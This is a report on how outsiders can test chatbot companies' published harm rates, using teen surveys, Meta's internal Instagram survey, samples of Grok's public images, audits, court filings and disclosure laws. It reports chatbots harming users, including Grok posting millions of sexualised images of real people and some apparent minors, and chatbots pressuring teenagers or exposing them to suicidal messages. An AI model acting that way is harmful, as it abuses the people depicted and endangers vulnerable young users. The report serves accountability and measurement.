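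To fix a severe failure, a company has to find out why the safeguards failed, change them, test the new version on similar conversations and search its traffic for other people who experienced the same failure. It doesn't have to promise that the failure will never happen again, but it does need a rate to check that the failure has become rarer and that the chatbot hasn't started refusing people who need help.

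## How outsiders can check a company's figure

Chatbot companies hold the conversations behind their harm rates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. But outsiders can ask users what they have seen, collect whatever a chatbot posts in public, audit the company's work if it gives them access, or read internal documents that come out in court. Each of these methods can test part of a figure like Meta's 0.02%, but none can fully check it.

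### Asking teenagers

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 60.2% had used one and that 47.1% had experienced at least one of 13 potential harms. Of the harms HealthDay (2026) lists, the most common was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable, at 32%. About 23% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 13% reported being exposed to suicidal messages.

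The 47.1% is more than 2,000 times Meta's 0.02%, yet both could be accurate. The teenagers could report something that had happened at any time with any chatbot, while Meta's figure covers 30 days of its own products. A single bad response among thousands is enough to count a teenager in the 47.1%, but it barely changes a share of responses. The teenagers also judged for themselves what had made them uncomfortable, so they could report a chatbot that pressed them for a home address, which a classifier that looks for sexual content would miss.

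A survey can still contradict a company's figure, because each harmful response reaches only one user. That puts a ceiling on how many users a given rate can affect:

share of users affected ≤ harm rate per response × average number of responses per user

Suppose a company reports that 0.02% of its AI's responses to teenagers are sexual, and each teenager receives 100 responses in 30 days. Then at most 2% of them could have received a sexual response. If a survey of the same teenagers found that 10% had received sexual content in those 30 days, the true rate would be at least 0.1%, and the company would have missed at least four fifths of the sexual responses, unless the teenagers misremembered or used a broader definition of sexual content.

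Hinduja and Patchin's survey covers every chatbot and has no fixed window, so it is not such a test. If 0.02% of responses were harmful, users would need to receive at least 650 responses each, on average, for 13% of them to have seen a harmful one. ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages each per week in mid-2025, and at that pace they would receive 650 replies in 25 weeks. The survey result is compatible with a very low rate of suicidal messages, but it doesn't show that the rate is low.

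Surveys have problems with definitions and denominators too. Florida Atlantic University describes the 47.1% who experienced a harm in one place as a share of the teenagers surveyed and in another as a share of chatbot users. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats the figure as a share of users, which would make it about 28% of all the teenagers. If it were a share of all the teenagers, 78% of users would have experienced a harm. The 13% is also ambiguous. HealthDay describes these teenagers as exposed to suicidal messages, but a scholarly review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describes them as encouraged to engage in suicidal thoughts, which would be a much more serious failure.

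The sample included about 2,090 chatbot users, so the margin of error on the 13% is about 1.4 percentage points. But teenagers may differ in what they count as a chatbot. Hinduja and Patchin found that 11.4% used one every day or nearly every day. A Pew Research survey cited in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 28% used one daily, although the share who had ever used one was similar, at 64%.

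Some teenagers also give joke answers. If 2% of respondents ticked every harm for fun, the 13% would really be about 11%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But a harm that affected only 0.1% of teenagers would appear to have affected 2.1%. Joke answers therefore make surveys poor at measuring very rare harms, just as false positives do for classifiers.

Surveys are better at showing who is affected. The 13-year-olds reported several of the harms, including encouragement towards self-harm, more often than older teenagers did. A single rate for all users under 18 would hide that difference.

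### Instagram's internal survey

Meta has already had to explain a large gap between its harm rates and its users' experiences. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on protecting users until 2015, returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019 and considered the gap misleading. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told the US Senate that Meta answered reports of harm by talking about prevalence, which it defined too narrowly to capture users' distress.

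His evidence included a 2021 survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of problem, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The table compares some of the results with the rates Meta published for the last quarter of 2021 in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

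| What Meta measured on Instagram | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users who had at least one of the problems they were asked about | 7 days | 51.6% of users |
| Users aged 13 to 15 who received unwanted sexual advances | 7 days | 13% of users |
| Bullying and harassment | Fourth quarter | 0.05–0.06% of views |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Fourth quarter | 0.02–0.03% of views |

Much of the gap arises because the methods could detect different things. Meta's survey slides, which became public in a court filing in January 2024, show that 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances in the past week had received them in direct messages. The published rates exclude those messages. Policy definitions also contribute to the gap. Bejar testified that, during his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems users reported did not technically break the rules. In half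 of the cases teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

But citing the 51.6% as the share of users harmed by Instagram would exaggerate the harm, because the 22 problems included seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. The figure also underestimates how many users had any of the 22 problems, because Meta asked each person about only five, chosen at random.

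The 13% figure for unwanted sexual advances is far more informative, though Meta's researchers revised it down from 24.4%. Even the lower figure means about one in eight of these young teenagers received such an advance in one week. Bejar wanted companies to publish this kind of figure every quarter, alongside their financial results.

Meta linked the answers to records of how people used Instagram, such as the time they spent on it. A chatbot company could learn more by comparing answers with conversations. It could ask a random sample of teenagers whether they had received sexual content in the past week and, with their permission, check their conversations. If the classifier had labelled the conversations of many who answered yes as harmless, the company would have found a weakness in its classifier without relying on another language model.

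### Sampling public output

Outsiders can estimate a chatbot's rate of harmful responses when its output is public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, for example by putting them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH classified the sampled images with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised. Multiplying this share by the total gives about 3 million. The sample also had 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which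 CCDH scaled up to more than 23,000.

Random variation hardly matters for the larger estimate, whose 95% interval runs from about 2.97 million to 3.03 million images. The estimate for images of children rests on only 101 cases, so its interval is proportionally wider, at about 19,000 to 28,000. It is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the other images, about 20 of the 101 cases would be false positives.

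Two other groups counted Grok's images at about the same time. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to find sexual ones, then had people check a selection. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) counted images of people wearing very little.

| Source | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
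| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the dates and definitions differ. The agreement is good evidence that such images made up a large share of what Grok posted. If xAI, the company that develops Grok, had announced that 0.02% of the images Grok posted were sexualised, outsiders could have refuted that figure within days.

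Outsiders could not as easily establish how many of Grok's sexualized images were abusive. Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have edited photographs of themselves, so CCDH's evidence doesn't show that all 3 million images were nonconsensual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the AI detection company Copyleaks counted only images that appeared to be nonconsensual and found about one a minute on 31 December. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualized images a minute. Copyleaks called its count conservative and based it on the images it could observe, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how many people had consented.

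All these estimates also exclude images that people made in Grok's separate app and never posted. Even public posts can be hard to collect. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching sexual images on the site.

Private chats are much harder to sample because outsiders can't reach most of them. Researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, but they can't know how likely a teenager is to donate a conversation about sex or suicide, so they can't correct for the conversations people withhold. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux and colleagues (2026) instead analysed keystrokes recorded as young people used their devices. This method doesn't rely on memory, but it leaves out the chatbot's replies.

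Even a willing panel might be too small. A thousand teenagers who each donated 100 responses would supply 100,000 responses. If 0.02% of all responses were sexual and these were scattered among users, about 20 of the donated responses would be sexual. But if only 200 in every million teenagers received all the sexual responses, there would be about an 82% chance that nobody on the panel had received any.

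### Audits and court documents

An auditor can examine private data without making it public. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit its harm rates for posts in the last quarter of 2021, along with related figures such as the amount of content removed. EY concluded in May 2022 that Meta had calculated the figures fairly "in all material respects" and that its internal controls were suitably designed. Meta's summary of the audit's scope (2022) lists the controls, which covered how the company collected the data, moved it between systems and added it up.

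EY gave no assurance about Meta's policies or whether the company had applied them correctly when labelling content. Suppose reviewers look at 50,000 sampled posts, mark ten as nudity and miss another 40. Auditors checking only the calculation would confirm a rate of 10 ÷ 50,000, or 0.02%, although the true rate is 0.1%. EY also cautioned that different acceptable measurement techniques could give materially different results.

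Meta's figures have since proved unstable at the labelling stage. Besides the 2026 rise in nudity on Instagram, Meta blamed changes in reviewer training and workflow for much of an earlier rise in several categories, as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Meta plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports, and an audit from 2022 can't show how well those tools label posts.

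The audit was still worthwhile because it made it less likely that Meta had lost data, made arithmetic errors or reported numbers its own records didn't support. Nobody has comparable assurance about the 0.02%. To check a chatbot rate properly, though, an auditor would need independent experts to relabel a random part of the sample, including responses the company had marked harmless, without seeing the company's labels. The auditor would also need to check which conversations the company had left out. Bejar argued that companies could give outside experts the data they need while requiring those experts to keep the company's privacy promises.

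Courts can force companies to hand over documents they would not otherwise publish. The BEEF slides became public this way, as did Meta's red-teaming results in New Mexico. These documents are valuable because employees wrote them for colleagues rather than for the press. But lawyers select them to support a case, and they can be incomplete or years old. The BEEF slides became public two and a half years after the survey. A court could find out how Meta calculated the 0.02% by obtaining the original analysis, but only if someone had a legal reason to request it.

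Public officials can question a company without going to court. In May 2025, about a month after Meta gave the figure, attorneys general from 28 states wrote to the company about reports that Meta AI exposed children to sexual content (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Such a letter puts pressure on a company but isn't legally binding like a court order.

### Evidence of improvement

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, argued in The New York Times in October 2025 that the company should show evidence that it had reduced ChatGPT's mental health risks, not just say so. The day before, OpenAI had published estimates of how many users were in distress, but they covered only one period, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

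Adler had also warned that companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", as Raicu quotes him in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. She points out that OpenAI put its claimed reduction of 65% to 80% in the subtitle of its announcement.

A company can mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it tracks five unrelated harm rates and nothing about its chatbot changes. Because of random variation, each measured rate is about as likely to fall as to rise, so there is a 97% chance that at least one will fall. The company can announce that one and leave out the others. This is much harder to do if it commits in advance to publishing the same measures on fixed dates.

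Platformer was more positive about OpenAI's decision to publish, but it also hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI has since released rates for responses that break its policies, but these don't show whether the share of users with signs of psychosis or suicidal intent has changed.

Companies have reason to hesitate before publishing rates, because the most open ones may look like the most dangerous if others don't publish. OpenAI's estimates produced headlines about more than a million users discussing suicide, while competitors that published nothing avoided such headlines. A law requiring every company to publish rates would remove that disadvantage.

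### What the law requires

California's SB 243, the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots and the EU's Digital Services Act all require companies to provide information, but none requires them to publish the share of chatbot responses that are harmful.

| Law or inquiry | What companies must provide | Rates, counts or neither |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals and a description of safety protocols | Counts |
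| FTC inquiry | Answers to the regulator about how they test for and monitor harm | Neither, in public |
| Digital Services Act | Figures on reports, removals and other moderation, with error rates for automated moderation | Mostly counts |

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The office will publish the data. A low number could mean that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot failed to recognise those who were. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations with suicidal users. The first refers users to a crisis service in 9,000 of them and the second in 3,000. Someone who saw only the referral counts might think that the second chatbot had fewer suicidal users, when it had missed more of them.

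As part of an inquiry, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025, including Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain, among other things, how they measure harm to children before and after releasing a chatbot. The agency can therefore ask how a company arrived at a percentage. But the orders don't require the companies to publish their answers, so outsiders depend on what the FTC decides to release.

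The Digital Services Act has the most extensive requirements on methods. Platforms must report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest must also assess their risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Meta's reports under the act include counts of government requests and of removals that followed user reports. Like Facebook's first enforcement numbers, such counts leave out everything that nobody found or reported.

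Legislators wrote the act mainly for services that host or search for other people's content, so it is less clear how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot. Enforcement is also difficult. According to Platformer, the EU accused Meta and TikTok in October 2025 of breaking the rules by failing to give researchers access to data.

### What a checkable figure must state

A company could let outsiders check its rate without releasing any conversations. The table lists the minimum it would have to publish, with an invented example for the rate of sexual responses to teenagers.

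| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Sexual descriptions and romantic role-play, including any that company policy allows, with the full labelling guide |
| Unit | One response, judged with the whole conversation before it |
| Total count | 100 million responses to 1 million users |
| Dates | 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Sampling method | 480,000 responses drawn at random each day across the month, including chats that users later deleted but excluding voice |
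| Classifier error | Recall of 80%, with a plausible range of 60% to 90%; people checked every flagged response and removed false positives |
| Estimate and interval | 0.025%, with a range of 0.018% to 0.041% |
| Severity | 70 mild, 24 moderate and 2 severe responses among the 96 found |
| User group | 0.03% for ages 13 to 15 and 0.02% for ages 16 to 17, with separate rates for the assistant and the characters |

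Readers could check the arithmetic. The company found 96 harmful responses in 480,000, or 0.02%, and dividing by the recall of 80% gives 0.025%. At that rate, there were about 25,000 harmful responses in the month. The average teenager received 100 responses, so at most 2.5% of teenagers received a harmful one, or about 4% at the top of the range. Researchers could compare that maximum with survey results, and an auditor could relabel part of the sample.

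The two severe cases in the sample correspond to about 500 in the month, but random variation alone makes anything from roughly 60 to 1,900 plausible. The company should therefore also publish how many severe cases it confirmed through user reports and other searches, without adding them to the rate.

A company might reasonably worry that a detailed labelling guide would help people get around the filters that block responses, but it can measure harm with a separate classifier and keep the workings of its filters secret. It might also want to hide how much teenagers use its product. Rounding the totals would protect most of that information and still let readers see whether a falling rate came from fewer harmful responses or more homework questions. Anthropic's study of disempowerment already gives dates, a sample size, intervals, tests of its classifiers and rates by severity, so a chatbot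 company can clearly publish much of the list.
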